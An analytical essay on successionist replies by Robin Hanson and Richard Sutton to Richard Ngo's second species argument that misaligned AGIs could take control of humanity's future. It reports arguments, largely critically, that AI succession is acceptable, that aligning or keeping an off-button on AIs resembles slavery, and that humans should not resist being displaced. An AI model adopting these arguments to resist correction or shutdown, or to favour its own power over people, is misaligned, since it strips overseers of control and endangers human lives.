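# The successionist reply to Richard Ngo's second species argument

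## Ngo's argument and the step that successionists dispute

The second species argument is a case for regarding advanced AI as a danger to humanity. Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher who now works independently, named it and worked it out in detail in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). According to the argument, humans dominate the Earth because they are more intelligent than other animals. They may in turn build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the range of intellectual tasks that humans can. If they build AGIs that are more intelligent than themselves and have conflicting goals, control over humanity's future will pass to the AGIs, much as control over the gorillas' future passed to humans.

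Succession is the passing of control over the future from humans to AIs, whether or not humans survive. Most people who find Ngo's reasoning plausible assume that succession would be a catastrophe, and they see alignment, which means making an AI's goals fit what humans want, as the way to avoid it. Successionists think that succession is acceptable, or even desirable. The two whose arguments matter most here are the economist Robin Hanson, who regards AIs as humanity's descendants, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who thinks that succession is inevitable and that people should welcome it. Neither writes mainly in answer to Ngo, and they mostly do not mention him, but their arguments are still a reply to his because, if they are right, his conclusion is much less alarming than it looks.

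### The four premises

Ngo argues in his introduction that humans control the world more than any other species does because our intelligence lets us coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. He argues that AIs will eventually become better than humans at the tasks by which we maintain that control. If those AIs do not want to obey us, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo writes that it would then "lose the ability to create a valuable and worthwhile future".

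A footnote credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the same idea, which he calls the "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell asks whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. Gorillas are stronger than humans, and few humans wish them harm, but their survival depends on what humans decide to do with the forests.

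The rest of Ngo's report turns this comparison into four premises, which its conclusion restates together with the reasons for them.

1. *Humans will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves.* By intelligence Ngo means generalisable cognitive skill at understanding the world. Once an AI reaches the human level, developers can copy it as often as they like and make it larger than any brain, and AIs can learn from one another and help to improve their own successors.
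2. *These AGIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals.* Many training environments reinforce goal-directed behaviour, and a goal that an AI acquires on small tasks will sometimes generalise to a larger scope.
3. *Those goals will by default be misaligned with what humans want.* Human desires are complex and nuanced, and the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. Ngo regards the objective function, the score that training pushes an AI to increase, as one such tool. It influences what the AI comes to want without specifying it.
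4. *Misaligned AGIs would gain control of humanity's future.* They would do so through superior intelligence, technology and coordination. How easily depends on the speed of AI development, on how transparent the systems are, on how tightly people constrain them in use, and on how well humans cooperate politically and economically.

The fourth premise can hold even if no AI sets out to seize power. In the chapter on goals, Ngo distinguishes three routes to power: an AI may pursue it as a means to other goals, pursue it for its own sake, or gain it without aiming at it, for example because humans hand it over. Most of the debate up to 2020 concerned the first route. The third has since become easier to picture. In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, Will Marshall (2026) writes that the world is approaching a point where humans could transfer key decisions across global society to machines.

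Ngo does not hold the four premises with equal confidence. He is most confident in the first, then the fourth, then the third, and least in the second, and he means each judgement to be conditional on the premises before it. The chance that the whole argument is correct is then a product:

P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

Ngo does not assign numbers to these terms. As an illustration, someone who followed his ranking might put the four at 90, 70, 80 and 85 per cent, in the order of the formula. The probability that all four hold would then be about 43 per cent, which is less than even although each premise is probable on its own.

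Ngo is less sure of premises 2 and 3, which are about what AIs will want, than of premises 1 and 4, which are about what they will be able to do. He concedes that his arguments about AGI goals may rely too heavily on anthropomorphism, but argues that nobody knows how to reason about generally intelligent systems without some of it. Humans succeeded through a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as through intelligence, so a forecast that ignores motivation leaves out half of what made the human case important.

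That is a fair defence of asking what AIs will want, but it gives less support to any particular answer. Readers who reject premise 2 or 3 share Ngo's own doubts. Successionists mostly do not dispute those premises, and they can grant all four and still reject the conclusion.

### From lost control to lost value

Together, the premises imply a future in which AIs are in charge and pursue goals that humans did not choose. To conclude that this would be a catastrophe, the argument also needs the claim that such a future would be worth little. Ngo's introduction makes this claim in passing, when it mentions losing the ability to create a valuable and worthwhile future, but his numbered list omits it. Readers have tended not to notice the gap. *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles*, a summary of the report, goes directly from the four premises to an "existential threat to humanity". *Second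 species argument for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), which the research group AI Impacts published in 2024, states more explicitly that when a cognitively superior species arrives, humans lose control "and the future will lose most of its value". It also gives no separate argument for the loss of value.

Premise 3 partly closes the gap. Ngo defines misaligned goals as ones that aim at outcomes undesirable by human standards, so if misaligned AIs get their way, the result is by definition something humans would not have picked. But an outcome can be worse than the one people would have picked and still be good. Ngo also adopts human standards without discussing whether they are the ones that count. And his clause, read strictly, is only about *humans* losing the ability to create a valuable future, which leaves open whether somebody else might create one.

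In the illustration above, the missing claim is a fifth factor, the probability that the future is nearly worthless if misaligned AIs control it. Among people who agree with Ngo on everything else, someone who puts this probability at 90 per cent gets a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe, while someone who puts it at 10 per cent gets about 4 per cent.

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three outcomes as one: humans lose control, living humans are killed, and the future loses its value. Each can happen without the others. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes "handover", a vision common among people who work on AI in San Francisco, in which a benevolent AI directs civilisation and humans live on in comfort as its wards. Humans would lose control in this scenario, but nobody would be killed. Teslo and the people she criticises disagree about whether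 the future would also lose its value; she finds the vision closer to a dystopia than a utopia. Alternatively, AIs might kill everyone and then build a civilisation full of thought and happiness. The killing would be a monstrous wrong to the people killed, however well the AIs lived afterwards, but the long-run future would not be empty of value. Humans might also keep control for good and use it badly, for instance by establishing a permanent tyranny, so human control does not guarantee a valuable future.

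The gorillas are an awkward precedent on this point. They lost control of their future, and many lost their lives, but the species that displaced them went on to produce music, medicine and friendship. Few people think the world would have been better if gorillas had stayed on top. That is a judgment by human standards, and gorillas might disagree. Still, by those standards, one species' loss of control was not a loss of value for the world, and successionists invite humans to consider that they may now be in the gorillas' place.

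The jump from power to catastrophe is easiest to see in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, from the 2024 essay that opens the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Its only premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and its conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith considers this the most succinct argument for AI risk but admits that it is "very far from airtight". For example, people often compare AGI to the arrival of aliens, but humans get to build these aliens. He also regrets that the story of conflict between species leaves out the possibility that a new kind of mind might be a fellow creature as well as a competitor, and might deserve curiosity and care. He does not conclude that such a mind would be safe, and cites Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska because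 he loved them and was eaten by one.

Other objections, separate from the successionist one, apply at an earlier stage, to the species comparison itself. AI Impacts lists several. Elephants are far more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any obvious sense. A calculator is better at sums than any human but has no power over people. Human dominance may also owe less to individual brains than to culture, the ability to communicate and to store what others have found out.

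The objection from culture is the most serious of these, but its force is limited because AGIs could also share what they learn, probably faster than people can. Ngo already treats replication and cultural learning among many AGIs as important to how they would overtake humans. If these objections succeed, they show that AIs might not end up in control. A successionist expects AIs to end up in control and asks why that should be so bad.

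### Successionism

The idea is older than the term "successionism". The roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* presents intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. Moravec expected them to work for humans for a time and then, like grown children, seek their own fortunes while their makers faded away, and he was comfortable with this.

In 2015 the disagreement spread to people who were funding AI. Sigal Samuel recounts in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that the Google co-founder Larry Page thought humans should let digital minds take over, and accused Elon Musk, who disagreed, of "speciesism". The term comes from debates over the treatment of animals, where it means favouring one's own species merely because it is one's own. Page's accusation challenges the missing premise. If a future run by digital minds would be as good as one run by humans,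 a preference for the human one needs some further justification, and Page evidently thought Musk had none.

The word "successionism" dates from 2024, when the AI researcher Andrew Critch used it for the attitude of people who expect machines, as a successor species, to bring about human extinction, and who accept this. Others have since used it for milder positions too. *a case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin* distinguishes a strong form, which accepts the destruction of human civilisation as the next step in evolution, from a weak form, which accepts AI dominance so long as humans survive. Geoffrey Hinton's proposal for "maternal" AIs that would look after people is weak successionism by this definition. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, writes that successionist views all present humanity's replacement as some mixture of desirable, heroic and inevitable.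 Kulveit mostly examines why such views would spread, and suggests that they relieve the distress of thinking about AI risk. That may well be true of some believers, but it has no bearing on whether they are right.

Another distinction, from 2026, fits the three outcomes better. *Control successionism* is the view that human judgement should no longer steer the future. Its mild form calls for little more than new institutions in which AIs do some of the governing because they are harder to corrupt. Its stronger form holds that humans should not do the choosing and valuing at all, even in their own lives. *Experiential successionism* is the view that a universe containing only AIs, with no humans or other organic life, could have moral worth, and perhaps more than a human future. A person can hold the first view and find the second appalling, as most supporters of a handover presumably do.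 Only the second view requires AIs to have experiences that matter, since otherwise nobody would be left to benefit.

Public statements often don't make clear which kind is meant. On 5 October 2026 Musk, once Page's opponent, wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has no further role. Émile Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took Musk's statement to mean that AI should replace humans, and Teslo thinks that Musk has accepted the possibility. The statement is compatible with a future in which humanity's descendants are alive and well, but it does not make their survival a condition of success.

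In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres objects to the label because it draws attention to people who would hand the world to separate AIs and away from a larger group in Silicon Valley who want to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Many in this second group reject AI successionism, yet they too expect posthumans to replace the biological species. The objection is a useful warning that others also welcome an end to *Homo sapiens*, but the two groups need different answers, because a person who hopes to survive as an upload is not relying on the claim that an AI could be a satisfactory heir.

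That claim has supporters inside the industry. In September 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in New York on the idea of a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Samuel attended and met a researcher from a major AI company who said it would be all right if no humans survived. The researcher explained that AIs learn from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

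Ngo is at least willing to discuss posthuman futures as possibly good. In 2025 he was a guest on Faggella's interview series, in an episode that Faggella titled *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*. His 2020 report also leaves room for such futures. Ngo's worry there is that AIs will gain too much power and use it "in ways we don't endorse", so a future without humans in charge could be acceptable if humans endorsed it on reflection. A successionist like the researcher in New York asks for less, only that the AIs came from us.

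## Hanson's argument that AIs are our descendants

Robin Hanson has the most developed account of why it should matter that AIs came from us. He makes his case in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, an essay Quillette published in August 2023. He was an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, before he became an economist.

Hanson claims that evolved creatures instinctively tend to be wary of rivals who live at the same time, even rivals much like themselves, and to indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour. For billions of years these were mostly in DNA, but in humans, he argues, most of them have been in culture for at least the last ten thousand years. People are now handing that culture to AIs. Because we want AIs to share our world, we give them tendencies to express and value such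 things as laughter, friendship, music, law and democracy, and AIs that help to build better AIs will tend to pass these on. Hanson concludes that AIs carry our genes in this sense and are literally our descendants, so fighting them because they are strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake".

Hanson offers an analogy with space travel. Suppose someone argues that we should let nobody leave Earth. Earth dominates space now, but space is much bigger, so space people would eventually dominate Earth and might even kill everyone here. Hanson replies that there are no space people yet. Those who go will be descendants of people alive now, so nobody has an evolutionary reason to be hostile to them in general. On his view, AIs would likewise be descendants who spread out into the space of possible minds.

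If Hanson is right that AIs are our descendants, gorillas are the wrong precedent. They are our cousins, not our ancestors, so they lost control of their future to a coexisting rival, which is the situation in which Hanson thinks wariness makes sense. A better precedent would be the extinct apes from which humans descended, and few people think of their disappearance as a defeat.

Hanson's essay also gives reasons to doubt that AIs will suddenly become able and willing to kill everyone, chiefly that innovation mostly comes in small steps and that developers monitor AI agents closely. These reasons dispute Ngo's premises, but his claim that AIs are our descendants would matter even if the premises were true.

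### What counts as a descendant

Some readers took "descendant" as a metaphor because AIs have no DNA. Hanson replies in an undated follow-up on his blog, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, that he means the word literally, as a technical term in the general theory of Darwinian selection, of which selection on DNA is a special case. Some things tend to cause similar things in the future, which have the same tendency. These similar future things are their descendants, and selection favours the tendency to produce them wherever selection can operate. A thing's descendants include its own later self and existing things that it makes more like itself. For example, a teacher whose pupils copy her habits has cultural descendants even if she has no children.

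Hanson applies the definition to some odd cases and accepts the results. If you kick some pebbles and they knock other pebbles the same way, those pebbles are technically your descendants. They are poor descendants because they share very few features with you and friction soon stops them, ending the line. An avalanche lasts longer but also stops. A computer virus that copies itself also starts a lineage, probably a short one, though it might last longer if the virus could change its copies. A novel resembles its author in some ways and may lead other people to write similar novels, making those people and their books the first author's descendants. But novels depend on people to reproduce far more than people depend on novels.

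Advanced AIs do better than any of these. Hanson thinks that they are inheriting almost everything in our culture that they can, and that they will become able to inherit more. He also says that the descendants most worth indulging are those who inherit more of your features, most need your support, least hurt your other descendants, and seem most likely to reproduce and spread in a broad range of circumstances. He expects AIs to do well by this standard.

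The standard matters more than the definition, because if a kicked pebble counts as a descendant, descent alone gives nobody a reason to indulge anything. Hanson had already described AIs as descendants in a comment on a chapter about AI risk by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. The person who reposted the comment online as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"* objected that you can call a nuclear weapon design our child, but you would not adopt the same policy towards it as towards a child. Somebody has to show that AIs resemble children in the relevant respects.

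AIs meet some of Hanson's own criteria better than others. They would probably spread widely, and they inherit a good deal from us, although how much of that we value is a separate question. They need our support today, but an AI powerful enough to worry Ngo would not. The criterion about hurting other descendants reopens the original dispute, because our children and grandchildren are descendants too. AIs that take control and pursue goals that conflict with human ones could do very badly on it. Hanson expects AIs to do little harm, but this is again his forecast, which a definition of "descendant" can't replace.

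The ordinary meaning of "descendants" also counts against Hanson's argument. His book *The Age of Em* describes a hypothetical economy of "ems", emulations of human brains that run on computers, and treats them as the reader's descendants. In a review on Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan objected that to almost everyone the word means biological humans, whom the book hardly discusses. Hanson can fairly answer that technical terms often differ from everyday ones, but then he isn't entitled to assume that people's affection for descendants in the everyday sense carries over to his technical one.

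### Genes and memes

Tim Tyler, who blogs about cultural evolution, accepts that AIs will probably inherit from us but thinks Hanson's argument fails. In *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), he objects that Hanson's definition of "genes" lumps DNA together with memes, the units of culture that people copy from each other. A human carries many independent lines of inheritance, each with its own generations and descendants. AIs would continue our memes while possibly wiping out our DNA. Tyler therefore sees resistance to AIs as competition between lineages, not as an evolutionary mistake or a failure to recognise a relative. He adds that selection does not favour indulging all descendants indiscriminately, since Hanson's definition would count even the bacteria that leave your gut as your descendants.

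I think this is right about the weakest joint in the argument, namely the move from instincts to culture.

Hanson starts from parents' indulgent instincts toward their children. Those instincts evolved because they helped parents pass on DNA, so they are poor evidence about how anyone should treat purely cultural offspring. Hanson only partly answers this objection in his follow-up, where he writes that encoding in DNA was a temporary choice that was never going to last forever. That may be a good prediction of which lineage will win, but it doesn't give the losing side a reason to be content.

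In Hanson's favour, human attachment does not simply follow DNA, since people love adopted children and take pride in their students. But as one reader of the follow-up observed, people rarely care about descendants just for being descendants. They care about particular people they know, and about humanity for the traits that humans share. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, the transhumanist James Hughes (2026) opposes the creation of "completely alien machine minds" but welcomes the gradual, democratic enhancement of human beings, so his objection can hardly be a simple fear of change.

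### Why care what selection favours?

Even if selection did favour people who indulge AIs, that would not show that anyone ought to want such tendencies to spread. Hanson comes closest to answering this in *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, a May 2023 blog post about how to work out what we value in futures very unlike the present. Our values come from a long series of accidents, and he asks which of those influences we should embrace and which we should discard as errors. At one extreme, you embrace every accident that shaped you. At the other, you regard yourself as a product of natural selection, of both genes and memes, whose core aim is to keep winning that competition, and you discard whatever does not help. Hanson can find no principled position in between. He finds the first extreme hard to accept, so he leans towards the second, though he admits that it might feel awkward.

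We evidently care what our descendants are like. A reader of the post imagined two futures. In one, your descendants have become mouse-like rodents without higher intelligence, and aliens who are fond of them carry them all over the galaxy for millions of years. In the other, your descendants are intelligent people, few in number and confined to Earth. The rodents do far better by the standard of natural selection, but almost anybody would choose the people.

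The lack of an exact boundary doesn't force anyone to an extreme either. A person can keep kindness and give up tribal hatred without a general theory of which evolved traits to keep. Agnes Callard, a philosopher, raised the underlying difficulty with Hanson on their podcast, Minds Almost Meeting. She said that evolution can explain where our motivations came from, but that a purpose is something good to aim at, and it isn't clear that anyone could inherit one through evolution. Hanson still returned to his theme in autumn 2026, in the posts *Don't Other AIs* and *Prefer Evolved To Folk Morality*.

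### Descendants who are also rivals

Hanson is careful to say that *today* future AIs are descendants and not coexisting rivals. He grants that once Earth people and space people both exist, it might make sense to promote your own side. The same reasoning must apply to AIs, so his argument holds only until they arrive. But living humans already know which side they will be on, and anyone who expects to share the planet with a dangerous rival has most reason to act before the rival exists.

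Hanson's 2012 comment makes the contrast between rivals and descendants look weaker still. He argued that human capacities grow ever faster and that values change faster with them. Because lifespans have not shortened, people see more change in a lifetime, and older generations increasingly overlap with younger, more powerful ones whose values they dislike. To show that Muehlhauser and Salamon's fears had little to do with AI in particular, he replaced "machines" with "descendants" in one of their passages. The passage, which warns that such beings might destroy us incidentally, is no less alarming after the substitution.

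Caplan's review gives a rough idea of how fast the danger could build up. Ems would think so quickly that they would live through millennia in one human year. Suppose that each generation of ems has only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property. If a human year holds about a hundred em generations, the chance that one of them does so within the year is

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39

which is close to the 40 per cent that Caplan gives. The sum assumes that the risk stays constant and that each generation decides independently, and ems who had respected human property for ninety generations might well go on doing so. Caplan doesn't actually expect a revolt, because he thinks that employers would copy only docile people. But his arithmetic shows that good relations would have to be extremely stable by the standards of the faster party.

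In a passage of the book that Caplan quotes, Hanson replies that humans could live as the retirees of the new economy. We do not kill our retirees and take their savings, partly because doing so would threaten legal and financial systems that everybody relies on, and partly because we have social ties to them. He has also pointed out that farmers did not exterminate all foragers. One reader answered that foragers survived mainly on land that farmers could not reach or did not want.

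Hanson's argument gains more from his doubt that AIs will form a single side, noted by a commenter on Carlsmith's *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), an essay about Hanson's views. Clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else, but they have too little in common to try, and future conflicts may divide AIs from one another too. This undermines the picture of two species at war, though people without power can also lose everything when others fight.

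### From descent to freedom

Hanson concludes that we should let AIs choose what they will become. In the Quillette essay, he writes that people who fear AI would permit only fully aligned systems, by which they mean "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled" ones. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he compares this with how we treat human descendants. We teach them when they are young but do little else to control their culture, and they are free to change it as adults. Many people are horrified by the idea of giving digital minds the same freedom, but to Hanson their alternative "looks a lot like slavery".

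In 2012 Hanson was less categorical. He noted that parents have long tried to imprint their values on their children, with modest success. He objected to a more thorough approach he called value totalitarianism, in which everything that affects values is centrally controlled to prevent any change the controllers do not want. It reminded him of children so indoctrinated that they can no longer question what they were taught. He also doubted that it would work, since either every team building AI would have to agree on good values or the first to succeed would have to stop all the others. Even so, he concluded that it deserved to be among the options.

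Carlsmith replies that the charge of brainwashing confuses changing a mind with choosing which mind to create. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to fill the universe with paperclips. You divert it to a button that will create Bill, who believes in moral duties. You have not brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. The person who reposted the 2012 comment argues similarly that if choosing a friendly design over an unfriendly one is brainwashing, choosing the unfriendly one is brainwashing too, since designers have to choose something and the easier design has no special claim to exist.

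This is a good answer to the accusation as Hanson usually phrases it, but it covers less of what developers do once an AI exists. They make an AI by adjusting the same network many times, and if a being with interests is already present partway through, they make the later adjustments to that being. Nobody knows whether or when such a being emerges. Confining a finished AI, or retraining it against its wishes, is also unlike diverting a boulder.

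Hanson's considered objection seems to concern this later stage. A reader asked him about a mind that wants nothing more than to clean houses for a subsistence wage. He replied that such work is not slavery, and that his main criterion is whether digital minds are allowed to evolve their own culture. This seems to let designers choose what a mind initially wants, as long as they do not permanently fix those wants in it and its successors. Someone could accept this and still insist on creating only minds that are safe to set free.

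Carlsmith takes the worry seriously. He points out that people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, are generally willing to care about the welfare of digital minds, so prejudice against silicon cannot explain their fears. But he admits he is still uneasy about anyone deciding what future minds will value. He doesn't think those minds' gratitude would settle the matter, because almost any being, even one that wanted to maximise suffering, would be glad that nobody had steered the process that made it towards creating a different being.

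### AI as a remedy for maladaptive culture

More recently Hanson has argued not only that people should tolerate AI descendants but that civilisation may need them. His reason is what he calls cultural drift, the tendency of a culture to change in harmful ways when too little selection corrects it. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises a 2024 talk in which he argued that the world has far fewer distinct cultures than it did a few centuries ago, and less war and famine to weed out the ones that work badly. He sees falling fertility as the main symptom of drift. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* he predicts that world population will start to shrink within a few decades, that innovation will then stall for a long time, and that small, insular and fertile groups such as the Amish will eventually replace the dominant culture.

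He thinks digital minds could prevent this because a competitive economy could copy them quickly and in huge numbers, and competition among them would restart selection. In that post he judged them the most likely remedy, but did not expect human-level AI within the roughly 70 years of innovation he thought remained. In July 2026, he wrote in *The End of Culture* that the problem might be solved soon after AIs fully replace humans in the economy. He also lists remedies that do not depend on AI, including better ways to manage culture and more competent forms of government, but considers none of them easy.

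Tyler disputes the diagnosis of drift, which in biology means change without selection. He argues that the memes behind low fertility are under strong selection because they spread by diverting their hosts' resources away from having children. If he is right, culture is already well adapted to spreading itself, and more competition would not necessarily make it better for people.

The remedy also fits badly with the rest of Hanson's case. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he warns that people could block it by hating AIs too much and tying them to human culture, or by loving them too much and granting them rights that protect them from capitalism. The freedom he wants for AI descendants is therefore largely a freedom to compete in an economy where he expects most of them to live near subsistence, and few parents would want that for a child.

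Competition would also put at risk what AIs inherit from us. They are supposed to be our descendants because they carry on our laughter, friendship and love of liberty, but Hanson expects selection to move their cultures quickly away from ours, and it would keep only the traits that help AIs compete. *The Selfish Machine* discusses the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection would make AIs selfish. The essay's author, who has published on biological and cultural evolution, was alarmed enough by this prediction to write a paper-length response with the philosopher Simon Friederich, hoping to disprove it. If Hendrycks is right, the pressure that Hanson hopes will save civilisation could remove much of what made AIs seem like our descendants.

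## Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable and should be welcomed

Richard Sutton's case, unlike Hanson's, doesn't depend on what AIs inherit from us. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward, and he won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He expects large language models (LLMs), which learn by imitating human text, to give way to AIs that learn from their own experience. These are the AIs he wants to build, and they would inherit less from us than LLMs do.

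At a discussion in Toronto in June 2023, Sutton said it was arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton did not want to free every AI system (self-driving cars, for example), but thought that people might treat some more as citizens than as tools, and that keeping powerful ones as slaves would be unethical. In July he gave a keynote in Shanghai called "AI Succession". That month, according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession".

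### The four steps

In *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (September 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton to explain this position, and Sutton gave a four-step argument.

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, but will go on to superintelligence.
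4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. He made the same four points in a speech in Shanghai that month and added that certain organisations stoke fear of AI and benefit from it, as Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports.

The last step is close to Ngo's fourth premise, except that Ngo thinks the outcome depends on factors such as how well humans cooperate and how tightly they constrain the systems. Sutton also doesn't promise that our successors will want what we want. He told Patel that the reward function, which defines what an AI or an animal tries to achieve, is "arbitrary": it might be winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts. So he largely shares Ngo's forecast but disagrees about how people should feel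 about it.

Either a world run by augmented humans or a world run by AIs with no humans in it would confirm Sutton's conclusion, and somebody who dreads the second may be quite happy with the first. Even if one or the other is bound to happen, his argument doesn't establish which.

### Could states prevent it?

Sutton reasons that without a world government to forbid superintelligence, somebody will build it whatever others would prefer. But states have sometimes agreed on a ban without a common ruler. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) describe humanity as having no defined locus of authority and no explicit objectives, which resembles Sutton's premise of a divided world, but they also give an example of humanity acting as one. When scientists detected that CFCs, a family of industrial chemicals, were thinning the ozone layer, governments banned them, and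 the layer is gradually recovering.

Coordinating on CFCs was easier because industry found substitutes, and a country that kept using the chemicals gained little over its neighbours. If Sutton's fourth step is right, a country that secretly continued AI research might gain a great deal. Chin and colleagues themselves cite the nuclear arms race as one that increased the risk for every side. Coordination on AI would therefore be hard, but Sutton's argument works only if it is impossible.

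Sutton could defend his claim by pointing to the words "over time". If the yearly chance that somebody builds superintelligence stays above some fixed minimum, somebody almost certainly will eventually. At a constant 5 per cent a year, the chance of it happening within fifty years is about 92 per cent. But at 0.5 per cent a year it is only about 22 per cent, so a treaty that merely made the project slow and difficult could leave the decision to people not yet born.

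The first step of Sutton's argument relies on the absence of a central authority, and he also argues against creating one. In a lecture in Singapore in June 2025, he said that many calls for AI safety are really calls for centralised control, and he urged his audience to resist them. According to the host university's report, NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he believes that central authorities may abuse their power and that such control would stifle cooperation, which he regards as the source of all that is good. These are serious reasons, but urging people to resist central control presupposes that it is possible. If states could create such an authority, its absence is partly a choice. In Rifat's account, even the Toronto panel agreed that technology only appears to follow an inevitable path and that culture and individual decisions can matter.

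### From "inevitable" to "welcome"

Even if succession is inevitable, it doesn't follow that anyone should welcome it. One reader of Jan Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* compares succession to death, which people often reframe as natural or meaningful because they can't avoid it. But people who accept that they will die still take precautions, such as looking before they cross the road. Inevitability would at most make resistance futile, and Sutton's plea not to resist suggests that he thinks resistance might achieve something.

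Sutton's reasons for welcoming succession are separate from his argument that it is inevitable. He told Patel that the possible successions include bad outcomes as well as good ones.

Some of Sutton's reasons for welcoming succession concern science and the cosmos. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building an intelligence would be a triumph in that effort. It would also begin what Sutton counts as the fourth great stage of the universe, after dust, stars and life. Living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, produce intelligent children without knowing what intelligence is. Designers who understand intelligence could change it deliberately, and the AIs they design could design others. Sutton thinks we should be proud of starting this new stage.

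But a later stage could be worse than the one before it. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, criticizes cosmic arguments of this kind for treating humanity as expendable while also assuming that it has an important role in the cosmos as the stepping stone. Today's AIs also don't fit the picture of understood, designed minds very well. Developers train them without knowing in detail how they work, and Sutton himself complains that language models are "so uncontrolled, so unknown" that they are a poor way to do science.

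Sutton regards kinship with AIs as a choice. We can call them our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or say that they are not us and be horrified. Hanson thinks that descent is a fact which people can get wrong. Sutton's version is harder to refute but proves less, since other people are equally free not to regard AIs as family. Patel replied that kinship would not settle the matter, because Nazis were human too, and we would be very worried about handing power to the next generation if we expected them to be Nazis.

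Sutton answered that attitudes to change depend on how good you think the present is. He thinks it is "pretty bad" and humanity's record is far from perfect. Patel pointed out that the Bolshevik Revolution was also change, and that a Russian tired of the tsar would have been wise to ask what kind of change was on offer. A poor record is a reason to want something better, but it doesn't show that whatever comes next will be better.

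Sutton also denies that humans are entitled to run the future because they were here first. He asks how much control one species on one planet should have. He would prefer people to work on their own lives and families, because those who insist that the whole future must go their way will come into conflict. This warning is sensible, but it applies at least as much to people who build superintelligence, since they would be settling the whole future for everyone else.

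Patel also replied by comparing AI developers to parents. He said it would be wrong for parents to plan their son's presidency, but right for them to try to give their children sound values in case they end up with power. Developers could likewise aim for AIs that are honest and refuse harmful requests. Sutton asked whether there are universal values everyone can agree on. Patel doubted it, but said that parents teach their children values anyway.

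Sutton uses the same comparison to argue against control. In a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay by David Price, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length, Sutton asks whether you would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Most parents would not. But no child grows up able to overpower everyone else, and evolution has already given children most of the dispositions they need to live with other people. If an AI's reward function is arbitrary, its makers have to decide what it finds rewarding, which no parent has ever had to decide for a child.

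### Did humanity ever have control?

Faggella (2024) titled an interview with Sutton *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. Sutton similarly told Patel that most people have no influence over who controls atom bombs or nation states, and that he often feels even citizens don't control their states very much. If he is right, humans would have little control to lose to AIs.

Whether he is right depends on what control is. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. Control in this sense comes in degrees, and it always belongs to a particular person or group at a particular level. A woman who has no say over nuclear weapons may still reliably feed her family, and a country that cannot stop a war elsewhere may still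 run good hospitals.

By this definition, Sutton is right that nobody directs history as a whole, and Chin and colleagues agree that total control is an illusion. But they judge that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" in setting and achieving its goals. Sutton partly concedes this when he says that our families and our own goals are much more controllable than the universe. A powerful and indifferent successor could take away that everyday control, just as gorillas could lose their forests even though they never directed history.

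### Consent

Near the end of the interview with Patel, Sutton said that any change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, and called this "a very important point". This condition is hard to reconcile with his four steps. If people have no consensus about how the world should be run, they won't have one about handing it over either. And if the most intelligent things gain power regardless of what anyone wants, people can't prevent the change by refusing it.

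Sutton seemed to care less about consent when Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. In the passage Slashdot reproduces, he said that nothing is sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct. If humans were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK". That condition is demanding, but the people killed would not have consented.

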